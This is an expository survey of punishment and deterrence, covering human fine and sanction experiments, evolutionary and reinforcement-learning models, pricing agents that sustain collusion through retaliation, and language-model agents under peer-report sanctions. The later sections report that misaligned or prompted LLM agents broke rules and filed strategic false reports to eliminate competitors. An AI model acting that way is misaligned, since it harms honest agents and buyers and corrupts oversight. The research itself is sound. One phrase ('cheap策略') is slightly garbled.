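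Punishing contributors weakens deterrence. A player who free-rides on three full contributors gains 12 tokens, so contributing is the better choice if free-riders lose an average of 15 tokens to punishment and contributors lose none. If contributors lose 5, free-riding becomes the better choice, because free-riders then lose only 10 more tokens than contributors. When both groups lose the same amount, punishment does not deter free-riding, however severe it is.

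The motive for antisocial punishment is less clear. Some of it is revenge against the people most likely to have punished the free-rider in an earlier round. Some may be an attempt to come out ahead. Claessens and colleagues found partial support for this second explanation, since a few participants punished whenever it improved their position relative to the other player. But it was not the only motive, because people punished harmless players no less often when the fine was no larger than the fee, so that both players lost the same amount. None of the 2,010 participants punished harmless players exclusively, so antisocial punishment seems to be something many people do occasionally rather than the mark of a fixed type of character.

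### Antisocial punishment in evolutionary models

Many theorists have modelled the evolution of punishment by allowing only cooperators to punish. Perc and colleagues describe what happens when everybody can punish everybody in a public goods game that agents can also decline to join. Across 100,000 simulated populations with randomly drawn costs and benefits, cooperation became more likely when only defectors could be punished. When antisocial punishment was added, cooperation became about as unlikely as it was without any punishment, because agents with any strategy could use punishment against their competitors and it no longer favoured cooperators.

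Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, reply that second-order free-riding, which usually undermines the punishment of defectors, can also undermine the punishment of cooperators. Punishing cooperators lowers the punisher's own payoff, so defectors who leave it to others do better than those who punish.

Their model places four kinds of agent on a large grid: cooperators and defectors who never punish, cooperators who punish defectors, and defectors who punish cooperators. Each agent plays in overlapping groups of five and sometimes copies a neighbour, usually one with a higher payoff. A cooperator contributes 1 to a pot, which is multiplied by r and divided equally among the group. An agent loses β/4 for each group member that punishes it and γ/4 for each one it punishes.

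When r is 3.8, cooperators survive without punishment by forming clusters, and antisocial punishers hardly matter. The interesting case is r = 3, where clustering isn't enough. If the population contains only the two punishing types, the defectors win at every combination of β and γ. Adding defectors who don't punish can reverse the result:

1. Both kinds of cooperator decline quickly at first. A few punishing cooperators survive in places where their neighbours are defectors who don't punish.
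2. These cooperators spread into the ring of defectors around them, because they fine the defectors and the defectors don't fine them back.
3. On the outer side of the ring, the defectors who don't punish meet those who do. Both take the same share of the pot and suffer the same fines, but only the antisocial punishers pay to punish the nearby cooperators. In a group with two cooperators and γ = 0.36, this costs them 0.18.
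4. The ring therefore moves outwards and the cooperators follow it. Once the antisocial punishers have gone, the cooperators take over the ring as well.

The ring protects the cooperators from direct contact with antisocial punishers, which would be fatal. In one simulation, a large block of cooperators without a ring shrank, while a tiny block with one grew until it filled the grid.

A higher cost of punishing, γ, helps the cooperators here up to a point, because it makes antisocial punishers more vulnerable to defectors, who avoid that cost. With a low γ, the antisocial punishers can win, or the three types can replace one another in endless cycles. If γ is too high relative to the fine it imposes, punishing cooperators can't sustain the cost and defectors take over.

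Szolnoki and Perc show that free-riding can defeat antisocial punishment, but only in a huge population whose members keep the same neighbours instead of meeting at random. On a grid of 640,000 agents, the punishing cooperators nearly died out before the first protected cluster formed, and on a smaller grid they would probably have vanished by chance. The effect therefore can't be relied on in a village or a laboratory group of four. The model's antisocial punishers also punish every cooperator alike, whereas people who want revenge may single out those who punished them.

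### Fines as prices

An outside authority can avoid feuds by punishing on everyone's behalf, but its fines can also change how people see the act. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) reports an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for arriving more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents there roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

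This is impossible on a simple reading of the deterrence condition, since h went up and nothing else changed. The explanation in the title is that the fine replaced another deterrent. Suppose that an extra half-hour is worth 15 shekels to a parent, and that the guilt of keeping a teacher waiting is as bad as losing 20, so she arrives on time. If a fine of 10 turns lateness into a service she can buy, she no longer feels guilty and pays only 10, so she comes late. A fine of 30 would have kept her punctual even without the guilt.

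Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. Before the fine, parents didn't know what the centre might do if they were always late. The small fine led them to think nothing worse would happen, and removing it didn't bring back the uncertainty. The figures don't show which explanation is right. Under either one, a weak explicit penalty can deter less than a vague one, and withdrawing it is not enough to restore the earlier deterrent.

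### Certainty against severity

Cardak, Neelim and colleagues (2017), in *Would I lie to you?*, compared small and large fines in a game played by 80 advisers and 80 clients at Monash University in Australia. The adviser learns whether an investment-like situation is good or bad and sends a report to the client, who can believe it or ignore it. When the situation is bad, the adviser is tempted to call it good. Their formulas imply that a lie is worth 40 points more than the truth if the client believes it, and 10 points less if the client doesn't. The fine applies only to a lie that the client believes.

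In theory, the fines should raise clients' trust without reducing lying. Clients who expect fewer lies become more trusting, which makes lying more profitable again. In the predicted equilibrium, advisers lie in 4/9 of bad situations whatever the fine is, because at that rate clients are indifferent between believing and ignoring a good report.

The last column below is calculated from the payoffs and the share of clients who actually believed a good report.

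| Fine (points) | Chance that a fine follows | Advisers who lied | Clients who believed a good report | Average gain from lying (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 59% | 49% | 14.5 |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 56% | 15.2 |
| 50 | 10% | 29% | 69% | 21.1 |
| 50 | 50% | 24% | 71% | 7.8 |

The large fine halved lying even when it was unlikely to be imposed, while a small certain fine with the same expected value had no clear effect. In every row, lying earned more points on average than telling the truth, so an adviser who maximised expected points would always have lied. The advantage was largest under the large, rarely enforced fine.

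Fear of risk is one possible reason, though the results held when Cardak and colleagues accounted for participants' attitudes to risk. They found better evidence that participants saw the large fine as a sign of disapproval. In a follow-up experiment, they reduced the payoff from lying by the same expected amounts without mentioning a penalty. They estimate that up to two-thirds of the large fines' effect came from people's aversion to being penalised. The small fine produced no such aversion, but unlike the fine in Haifa, it didn't increase the behaviour it penalised.

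The claim that closer monitoring has no effect is too strong. It rests on comparing 24 per cent of 38 advisers with 29 per cent of 42. With groups this small, the result is compatible with a true reduction of more than 20 percentage points.

Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the sentence. After a bomb destroyed a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government stationed police outside Jewish institutions across the city. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (2004), by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, found that car thefts on the guarded blocks fell by about 75 per cent compared with other blocks, but that the police had little effect a few streets away. In Florida, the courts punish offenders far more harshly from their eighteenth birthday. *The Deterrence Effect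 of Prison* (2009), by David Lee and Justin McCrary, used arrests there and found that offending fell by only about 2 per cent at that age.

Differences between the settings can explain much of the conflict. The advisers at Monash read the exact fine and their chance of paying it just before they chose. A car thief can see a policeman, but he may have only a vague idea of the sentence for theft. The fine also followed within the hour, whereas a longer prison sentence adds years in the distant future, which an impatient offender hardly counts. Finally, the experiment raised the fine tenfold, from much less than the gain to more than the gain. A legislature that raises a sentence from five years to seven makes a smaller change to a penalty that already far outweighed the gain from most thefts.

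Becker's cheap策略 of punishing rarely but severely therefore has some support in the laboratory, where the experimenter makes sure that everyone knows the penalty. Outside the laboratory, a punisher first has to make the target aware of the threat, and visible enforcement does this better than a statute.

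## Learning agents that punish one another

A program that learns by reinforcement can't read a statute at all. It tries actions, receives rewards and penalties, and shifts towards whatever has paid best, so it finds out about a punishment only by suffering it. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps an estimate Q of what each action is worth and corrects it after every attempt:

new Q = old Q + η × (r + γ × M − old Q)

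Here r is the reward the agent has just received, M is the estimated value of its best next action, γ is the weight it puts on the future, and η sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose η = 0.1, γ = 0, and the estimates for offending and refraining both start at 0. As in the first worked case, offending brings a gain of 3 and punishment a harm of 10. The first offence goes unpunished, so the estimate for offending rises to 0.3. The second is punished, giving a reward of −7, and the estimate falls to 0.3 + 0.1 × (−7.3) = −0.43. The estimate for refraining is still 0, so the agent now refrains. To learn this, it had to offend, be punished and connect the punishment to the offence. That connection is much harder to make if the penalty arrives many steps after the act.

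Unlike a target that reasons about a threat, a learner does not refrain from the start or reconsider as soon as it hears that the punisher has gone. Once it stops offending, it gets no new evidence about the punisher, so its estimate stays at −0.43 until it offends again. Designers therefore make most learning agents occasionally act at random.

A learner also learns faster from a larger penalty, an effect that the deterrence condition leaves out. A guaranteed punishment of 4 outweighs a gain of 3, but the learner must be punished three times before its estimate of the offence's value falls from 0.3 to below zero. With a punishment of 10, once is enough. Cheang, José and Sichman, in *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, tested different fines on five learners that shared a regrowing resource. A regulator, itself a learning agent, set the limit on consumption.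 The two larger fines tended to lead to higher total consumption in the long run than the two smaller ones, and Cheang and colleagues suggest that learners get a clearer signal from larger fines. The smaller fines may also have been too low to deter, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### The punisher has to learn too

An agent that punishes another takes an immediate loss and benefits later, if the target behaves better. A learner has trouble connecting that improvement to its own earlier punishment. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, studied whether agents learn to punish anyway.

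Dasgupta and Musolesi used populations of five agents, each with separate neural networks for playing, for punishing and, where the rules allowed it, for choosing a partner. Each of the 2,000 episodes consisted of ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a chance to punish after every round. Either an agent could punish its own partner (direct punishment), or a randomly chosen outsider decided whether to punish (third-party punishment). They tried each kind alone and both together, with and without partner selection, and ran each of the six combinations 20 times.

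Every agent also had a public reputation score, which rose by 1 when the agent cooperated and by 2 when it punished a defector. The score fell by 1 when the agent defected and by 3 when it punished a cooperator, which Dasgupta and Musolesi call unjust punishment. Agents that chose their partners could see these scores.

A punishment took 3 from the target and 10 from the punisher, but the punisher got a bonus if the target had defected. With a bonus of 7, punishing a defector still left the punisher 3 worse off. No population learned to punish, and all ended in defection, even when punishers could gain a better reputation and agents could choose their partners. Reputation was therefore not enough to overcome second-order free-riding. With a bonus of 12, punishing a defector earned a net 2, and all six combinations led to cooperation.

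When agents could punish only their own partners, most defected at first and punished cooperators as well as defectors, which gave nobody a reason to cooperate. From about episode 140, they began to learn that punishing defectors increased their reward, and by about episode 265 they punished only defectors. Cooperation rose quickly around episode 350. Punishment then became rare because few defectors were left, and those few faced less pressure to cooperate. In the runs with partner selection, about a tenth of the population kept defecting.

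Third-party punishment had nearly the opposite history:

| | Direct | Third-party | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early punishment | often hits cooperators | mostly hits defectors | mostly hits defectors |
| Cooperation at the end | lowest | higher | highest |
| Unjust punishment at the end | none | some | some |
| Total reward at the end | highest | middle | lowest |

Dasgupta and Musolesi think that third-party punishers never fully learned whom to punish because cooperation spread too soon, leaving them few defectors to practise on. The payoffs fit this explanation. An agent that can't yet tell defectors from cooperators gains 2 for each defector it punishes and loses 10 for each cooperator, so punishing brings a net gain on average only if more than five sixths of its targets have defected.

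Dasgupta and Musolesi compare the bonus to a punisher taking an offender's property, but the offender loses only 3 and the punisher receives 12, so most of the bonus must come from outside the population. The experiment supports the claim that direct punishment works among learners when an outsider decides which acts deserve it and rewards the punishers well. The ranking by total reward probably doesn't depend on the bonus, since the populations with direct punishment did best at the end by punishing least.

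Letting agents see reputations when they decided whether to punish also did harm, because defection spread under both kinds of punishment. This may be because an agent with a bad record faces punishment whatever it does now, which raises q as well as p.

### Punishing those who don't punish

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), Robert Axelrod proposed a way to get unwilling agents to punish others without giving them a bonus for it. His agents could punish both those who broke a norm and those who saw a violation and let it pass. He called the rule of punishing the second group a metanorm.

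*Efficient Norm Emergence through Experiential Dynamic Punishment* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2012) describes a version of Axelrod's model in which each agent has two traits. Boldness is its chance of breaking the norm when it can, and vengefulness is its chance of punishing. A violation earns the offender 3 points and takes 1 from every other agent. Punishing takes 9 points from the offender and 2 from the punisher. An agent therefore saves 2 points by sparing an offender. A metanorm, under which agents are punished for sparing offenders, outweighs this saving if the chance of the 9-point penalty is above 2/9.

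A metanorm, which requires agents to punish those who spare offenders, is open to the objection that someone must then punish those who fail to enforce it, and so on without end. The model avoids this regress by using a single trait, vengefulness, for both decisions, so any pressure to punish offenders also makes an agent enforce the metanorm. This rules out, by assumption, an agent that would punish offenders but not those who spare them.

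A fixed penalty of 9 is also arbitrary. Mahmoud and colleagues give the example of a file-sharing network that blocks members who download without sharing. If ten minutes would be enough to reform a member, blocking it for thirty deprives the network of its files for twenty minutes. Other members might need longer than thirty. Their agents therefore remember one another's recent behaviour and set the penalty by this rule:

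penalty = (d / (d + c)) × d × u

where d is the number of violations the punisher remembers, c is the number of times the target complied, and u is a basic unit. With u = 9, one violation in ten brings a penalty of 0.9, and ten in a hundred bring 9. Ten out of ten bring 90. The memory covers only a limited period, so that a reformed offender doesn't go on suffering for its past. A similar rule sets the penalty for sparing offenders.

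Mahmoud and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents in a network where a few had very many neighbours and most had few. Fixed and adaptive penalties both brought boldness close to zero, but average vengefulness ended between 0.4 and 0.7 with the fixed penalty and between 0.7 and 0.9 with the adaptive one. The adaptive penalty still worked when u was only 1, while a fixed penalty of 1 failed.

Penalties under the rule were high at first and then fell. With u = 9, a bold agent with few neighbours faced penalties of up to 54 from one punisher, while a well-connected one, which more neighbours could punish, faced about 23. The penalty for sparing offenders peaked at 180, because a well-connected agent with many neighbours to punish loses 2 each time and needs a strong incentive to continue. A unit of 1 kept almost all penalties for violations below 9 but slowed learning.

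### Giving up on a target that doesn't respond

Under Mahmoud and colleagues' rule, an agent that keeps offending faces ever larger penalties until its violations fill the punisher's memory. If the agent can't learn, all this punishment is wasted. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, let the punisher give up instead. Their algorithm has three steps:

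1. Estimate defection. Each agent trains a neural network to predict which action by another agent would reduce its own reward the most, given what it sees and what everyone else is doing. The network assigns each possible action a probability σ, and more harmful actions get higher ones. An action counts as defection if its σ is higher than it would be if all the actions were equally likely.
2. Set the intensity. The punishment for a defection is σ divided by the highest σ of any action, so the worst action gets the full penalty. In a public goods game, an agent that kept everything got an intensity of 1, agents that contributed a tenth or a fifth got 0.79 and 0.70, and full contributors got 0.
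3. Decide whether to punish. The punisher divides the past into periods of equal length and counts those in which punishment failed. It failed if the target still defected more than a small tolerance allows and had not clearly improved on the previous period or on its earlier average. The chance of punishing is 1 minus the share of failures. If punishment failed in three periods out of four, the chance is 1/4.

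The target loses the intensity times a fixed penalty, and the punisher loses the intensity times a fixed cost. Agents learn how to play the game, but the three steps decide whether they punish. This solves the problem that Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents could not overcome when punishing was unprofitable. Brafman and Tennenholtz's warehouse designer used the same solution when she built punishment into her robots.

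Tang and colleagues derive the penalty δ at which agents learn to contribute when five players can each put 1 into a pot that triples. As in the earlier example with overseers, a player gains 0.4 by keeping the money, but now faces four punishers. The total penalty, 4 × δ, must therefore exceed 0.4, so δ must exceed 0.1. In their simulations, full cooperation needed a penalty of 0.3, or 0.2 if punishing cost no more than 0.4. They call the results highly consistent with the theory, but this overstates the agreement. The cost of punishing cancels out in the derivation, but a high cost made a small penalty fail in the simulations.

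They also compared the algorithm with seven other learning methods in four games played on a grid, with five runs each. In the Coin Game, an agent earns 1 for any coin it collects, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. In the snowdrift game, all four agents earn 6 when one of them clears a pile of snow, but the one that clears it loses 4. The stag hunt rewards agents that hunt together, and in the foraging game a few agents can damage the berries that everyone depends on. The algorithm did best in all four. D3C, a method in which agents share part of their rewards, came closest in the first two games but did worse in the foraging game than plain learners that ignored the problem.

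Rewarding agents for punishing is dangerous unless the evidence of wrongdoing is reliable. Two of the rival methods gave agents an artificial reward of this kind. In the Coin Game, agents using one of them ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. Agents using the other neglected the real rewards in three of the games and did worse than plain learners. Dasgupta and Musolesi's bonus avoided this because it depended on the target having defected and because punishing a cooperator carried a very large penalty.

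Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the algorithm one at a time. The scores are the total rewards of all the agents:

| | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained defection network | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 60.6 |
| No giving up | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from recognising defection. When all the agents use the algorithm, they soon stop defecting, so giving up on unresponsive targets makes hardly any difference. Giving up does help against opponents programmed always to defect, because the punisher stops losing payoff by punishing them.

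The comparison with other methods is somewhat uneven, since most of them had to learn to punish and the new algorithm did not. The rule for giving up also has a weakness, because an agent that can bear the punishment for long enough will teach the punisher to leave it alone. Tang and colleagues tested opponents that always defected and opponents that learned in the ordinary way, but none that held out on purpose. Mahmoud and colleagues' rising penalties work better against such a stubborn target, but worse against one that cannot change.

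### When punishment protects a cartel

Firms that agree to keep prices high have the same problem as contributors to a public goods game, since each gains by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs compete by setting prices. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the experimenters forced one to cut its price, the other retaliated for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

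Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, found a similar response between trading agents. Two agents must each sell 100 units of the same asset over ten periods, and every sale lowers the price for both. If each sells 10 units when the price is 10, both receive 9.96 per unit and the next period starts at 9.98. Each agent wants to sell before the other has pushed the price down, so competition makes both sell too early. They would do best together if each sold 10 units in every period.

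The agents had separate networks and rewards, and each saw only the prices so far and its own sales. In all ten pairs that Koulouris and Campajola trained, both agents still ended up selling more slowly and at better prices than in the competitive equilibrium, though they did not do quite as well as they would have by selling at an even rate.

To find out what kept the agents from competing, Koulouris and Campajola first trained a new agent against an opponent that always followed the usual schedule, and the new agent found a more profitable way to sell. They then forced one of the original agents to make the first trade of that plan and let it choose its own trades afterwards. The other agent observed the price change and sold more in periods 2 to 5, which lowered the price while the deviating agent still had most of its stock.

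Two tests, adapted from Sivachandran and Paleja's *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), check whether this response could really deter. The first compares the deviating agent's costs. Let G be what it gains by deviating if the other agent keeps to its usual schedule, and H what it loses when the other agent responds. Deterrence requires:

H ≥ G

This is the deterrence condition with a certain punishment and no false alarms. H exceeded G in all 10,000 paired cases.

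The second test asks whether the other agent changed its behaviour enough to cause such a loss. Let D be the number of units it sells in a different period because of the deviation. Let Ω be the most that shifting one unit can cost the deviating agent, and A the part of the loss that comes from the deviating agent's own later changes. With all costs measured over the whole sale, deterrence requires:

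D × Ω ≥ G − A

Suppose the deviating agent sells about 10 units in each period. Each unit the other agent sells in period 2 costs the deviating agent 0.10, because the lower price affects everything it still has to sell. In period 10 the same unit costs it only 0.02. The difference, Ω, is therefore 0.08, and if A is zero, the other agent must shift at least half a unit from period 10 to period 2 to cancel a gain of 0.04.

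The trained agents also passed this test, but that adds no independent evidence, because the second condition follows mathematically from the first. The test is more useful when a suspected punisher fails it, because if the punisher has shifted fewer units than the formula requires, its response can't be the deterrent.

Koulouris and Campajola offer two further reasons to call the response punishment. First, the response left the punisher's own average payoff almost unchanged, although nearby schedules would have earned it more and hurt the deviating agent less. This is weak evidence, because an imperfectly trained agent might also miss those schedules. Second, trades that matched the tested deviation became more common during training until about episode 18,000 of 40,000 and then declined, as they would if the agents were learning to avoid provoking the response. But the training procedure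 also steadily reduced random experimentation until episode 30,000, which could explain part of the decline.

The experiment covered two agents and one deviation, in a market with almost no random price movements. The punisher's adjustments were on the order of hundredths of a unit, so ordinary price noise might well hide both the deviation and the response. Price is the only signal these agents have, so noise in it would bring p and q closer together.

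If the result carries over to real markets, buyers lose, because they pay more than they would if the sellers competed. The deterrence condition does not depend on whether the forbidden act is harmful. A cartel member that cuts its price hurts the other members as a free-rider hurts a group of contributors, and the same punishment works on both. Tang and colleagues' network would also treat both as defection, since it applies that label to any act that hurts the punisher. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's game, punishment served the whole population because the designers had decided in advance which acts earned the bonus.

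When agents form a cartel, it helps to weaken the punishment that sustains it. As Koulouris and Campajola describe it, Sivachandran and Paleja's method penalises agents during training for changing their behaviour in response to past events, and adds invented experiences in which deviations go unpunished. In experiments with competing sellers, this reduced both collusion and retaliation. The same training would presumably also weaken punishment that preserves a shared resource, so whoever applies it needs to know which kind of cooperation the punishment supports.

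## Language-model agents under sanctions and peer reports

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies now use these models as agents that advertise products or answer customers. Unlike Q-learning programs, these agents can read written rules, so a platform can tell them its rules and penalties before any of them breaks one. It can also ask them to report one another, which saves the expense of monitoring them all.

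In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this arrangement in simulations where half the agents tended to comply with the rules and half did not.

### Three simulated environments

Each simulation lasts up to 15 rounds. The agents read the rules and their goal at the start and see their results after every round.

- In social media marketing, 16, 32 or 64 agents each advertise a product. In every round, 64 simulated users vote for the post they like best, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
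- In the chatbot market, pairs of agents answer the same request, and five simulated users pick the better answer. The winner gets 1. The rules come from OpenAI's policies.
- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish, and each can take up to 100 per round. The stock regrows by at most 225 fish per round, and the fishery closes for good if fewer than 100 are left. The rules follow a United Nations code for responsible fishing.

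All the agents in the main experiments ran on Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from Alibaba. Ye and Steinhardt produced the non-compliant half in two ways. They gave some models extra training on bad advice and insecure code. This material was unrelated to the three environments, but earlier research had found that training on it makes models misbehave more generally. They prompted others to win at all costs, and two harsher versions of this prompt also hinted at or openly recommended reporting competitors to get rid of them.

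The simplest enforcement rule removes any agent that another agent reports. A removed agent earns nothing for the rest of the simulation.

### Why agents file false reports

The agents with bad extra training broke the rules much more often than the compliant agents. In the marketing and chatbot environments they also filed many more false reports, although nobody had trained or told them to. One wrote in its reasoning that it would report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Under the simplest rule, compliant agents disappeared from these two environments nearly as fast as the others.

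For example, suppose that 16 of 32 marketing agents are non-compliant and each reports one other agent at random per round. A compliant agent escapes all 16 reports with a probability of (30/31)¹⁶ = 0.59, so it has a 41 per cent chance of removal in the first round. A non-compliant agent has a 39 per cent chance, because it doesn't report itself. Honest reports raise the non-compliant agent's risk, but the platform treats every report as proof, so the chance of punishment after refraining (q) stays close to the chance of punishment after acting (p).

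An agent that falsely reports a competitor gains very little. If all 64 users vote, 32 agents get two votes each on average, and removing one of them raises the average to 2.06. But the reporter loses nothing by reporting, so even this small gain is enough to make a false report worthwhile. The removed competitor's votes are worth the same to the reporter whether or not the competitor obeyed the rules.

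In the fishery, by contrast, an agent gains more from removing some competitors than others. Twenty agents can take about 11 fish each per round without running down the stock, so an agent that takes 100 uses as much as nine restrained ones. Even a selfish agent therefore gains most by reporting those that overfish. The agents with bad extra training filed mostly accurate reports there, and the simplest rule removed non-compliant agents faster than compliant ones.

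Ye and Steinhardt take this contrast as evidence that the false reports are strategic. In samples of transcripts, the model that judged violations flagged 55 per cent of agents in the fishery and 56 per cent in the chatbot market, so the contrast does not arise simply because more agents broke the rules in the fishery, which would have made careless reports accurate more often. However, every agent in the fishery can see what the others caught, whereas a marketing agent sees only the most popular posts, so better evidence could explain part of the contrast.

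The agents don't seem to weigh their incentives very precisely either. Removing one competitor out of 15 is worth much more than removing one out of 63, yet the rate of false reports hardly changed with the number of agents. The agents that Ye and Steinhardt had prompted to win at all costs didn't respond to the fishery's incentives. They reported almost everybody, and the fishery collapsed within three rounds because most of the agents were gone.

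### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt call the simplest rule Naive and compare it with four others. Under one of these, Checked, a small language model reads the accused agent's recent actions, and the platform removes the agent only if this verifier finds a clear violation. This protects many compliant agents, but the platform has to check every report, and a false reporter loses nothing by trying again.

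Backfire uses the same verifier and also removes any agent whose report the verifier rejects. Both false and honest reports now carry a risk. In the marketing example, a successful report gains the reporter 0.06 votes per round and a rejected one loses it 2. An agent that cares only about votes should therefore stay silent unless it is about 97 per cent sure that the verifier will accept its report.

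RepVote replaces removal of the reporter with a reliability score:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the verifier has upheld, and f is the number it has rejected. A new agent starts with a score ρ of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's ρ to the accused agent's suspicion total and calls the verifier only if the total reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but after one rejected report its score falls to 1/2, and its next accusation needs support from another agent.

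An agent can exploit this rule by mixing false reports with accurate ones. EscRepVote makes that harder by counting the first rejected report three times, the second six times, the third nine times and so on:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

The table gives the score of an agent whose reports have all failed, and the number of accurate reports it would need to get back to 2/3.

| Rejected reports | Score, RepVote | Score, EscRepVote | Accurate reports needed, RepVote | Accurate reports needed, EscRepVote |
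|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

An agent that files its accurate reports first can file ten false reports out of 30 under RepVote without falling below 2/3, but only two under EscRepVote.

The escalation also penalises honest agents that stay on the platform for a long time. Suppose the verifier upholds 19 of every 20 reports by a careful agent. The agent's score falls below 2/3 at the sixth rejection, after 120 reports, and then keeps falling. This hardly matters in a 15-round simulation, but on a permanent platform, reports from the most active honest agents would gradually lose their influence. Mahmoud and colleagues' agents avoid a similar problem by forgetting old violations.

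### Which agents the mechanisms remove

To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt track the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each mechanism has removed over time. A mechanism scores 1 if it does no better than removing agents at random. If both shares grow in a fixed proportion, the score is the violators' share divided by the compliant agents' share, so a score of 3 means that a violator is three times as likely to be removed as a compliant agent. The table shows the results for agents with bad extra training ("trained") and for agents whose prompt openly recommended false reports ("told").

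| | Marketing, trained | Marketing, told | Chatbots, trained | Chatbots, told | Fishery, trained | Fishery, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 3.00 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 4.23 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 7.65 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 1.94 | 2.39 | 1.83 | 4.47 | 2.23 |

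Backfire works best when non-compliant agents constantly file false reports, because each rejected report removes the agent that filed it. In the chatbot market with trained agents, Backfire did worse than chance because it also removed compliant agents for honest mistakes or the verifier's errors. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations that Ye and Steinhardt tested, including six with milder prompts. They report that their best mechanism removed half as many compliant agents as Naive while removing the same share of violators.

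Small differences between the scores mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt tested EscRepVote again with half as many runs, its score against trained marketing agents was 3.40 instead of 2.76.

A high score also doesn't guarantee deterrence, because the score reflects the ratio of p to q, while the deterrence condition depends on the difference between them. A mechanism that removes 3 per cent of violators and 1 per cent of compliant agents can score as well as one that removes 90 per cent and 30 per cent, but violating raises an agent's risk of removal by only 2 percentage points under the first, compared with 60 under the second.

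The scores measure which agents each mechanism removes, not whether the threat of removal makes agents behave better. The agents had little chance to learn from that threat, because they saw a list of removed agents but got no direct feedback about whose reports the verifier had upheld, and they could look back only five rounds. If an agent doesn't know that its reliability has dropped, the drop can't discourage its next false report and only helps the platform ignore that report.

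The fixed half-and-half population matters when using these mechanisms, because the share of violators strongly affects how many compliant agents a platform removes for each violator. Suppose a platform removes 60 per cent of violators and 20 per cent of compliant agents. With 50 of each, it removes 30 violators and 10 compliant agents. If only 5 agents in 100 are violators, it removes 3 violators and 19 compliant agents at the same rates.

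The simulated users and the judge were also language models. The judge agreed with a more expensive model on 81 to 89 per cent of agents, but missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that the other model found. Unlike the verifier, the judge could read the agents' private reasoning, so some of the violations it found were invisible to the platform. It could judge an agent only by what it did before removal. A fast mechanism may seem to remove more compliant agents than it really does, because some of them had not yet had time to misbehave.

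### Do sanctions make language models contribute?

A group could also try to make free-riders contribute instead of removing them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran 15-round public goods games with seven agents each. In every round, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put in that group's pot. The pot grew by 60 per cent before the members shared it equally. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

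If all seven join the same group, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens gains 15.4. The other six can cancel that gain by spending one token each on punishment, so the threat could be strong enough to deter it if they were willing to carry it out.

The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues. The last two models are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

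| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

All four conventional models in the experiment contributed more on average than any of the reasoning models. In its explanations for contributing nothing, o1-mini cited its group's lack of any means to enforce cooperation, though it had usually chosen that group itself.

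The experiment doesn't show that sanctions caused the high contributions, because the agents chose their own groups, and models that would have contributed anyway may have chosen the group with sanctions. GPT-4o cooperated without punishing, and Llama cooperated while punishing very little. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask whether the models understand deterrence or simply prefer friendly interactions. The models date from early 2025 or before, and two of the reasoning models had only one run each.

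A cleaner test compares the same models with and without a punishment stage. Teo (2026) ran the standard game, with four players and ten rounds, on six sizes of Qwen 2.5 in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. The option to punish raises final-round contributions by about twelve tokens in people, but it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens in the models, depending on size.

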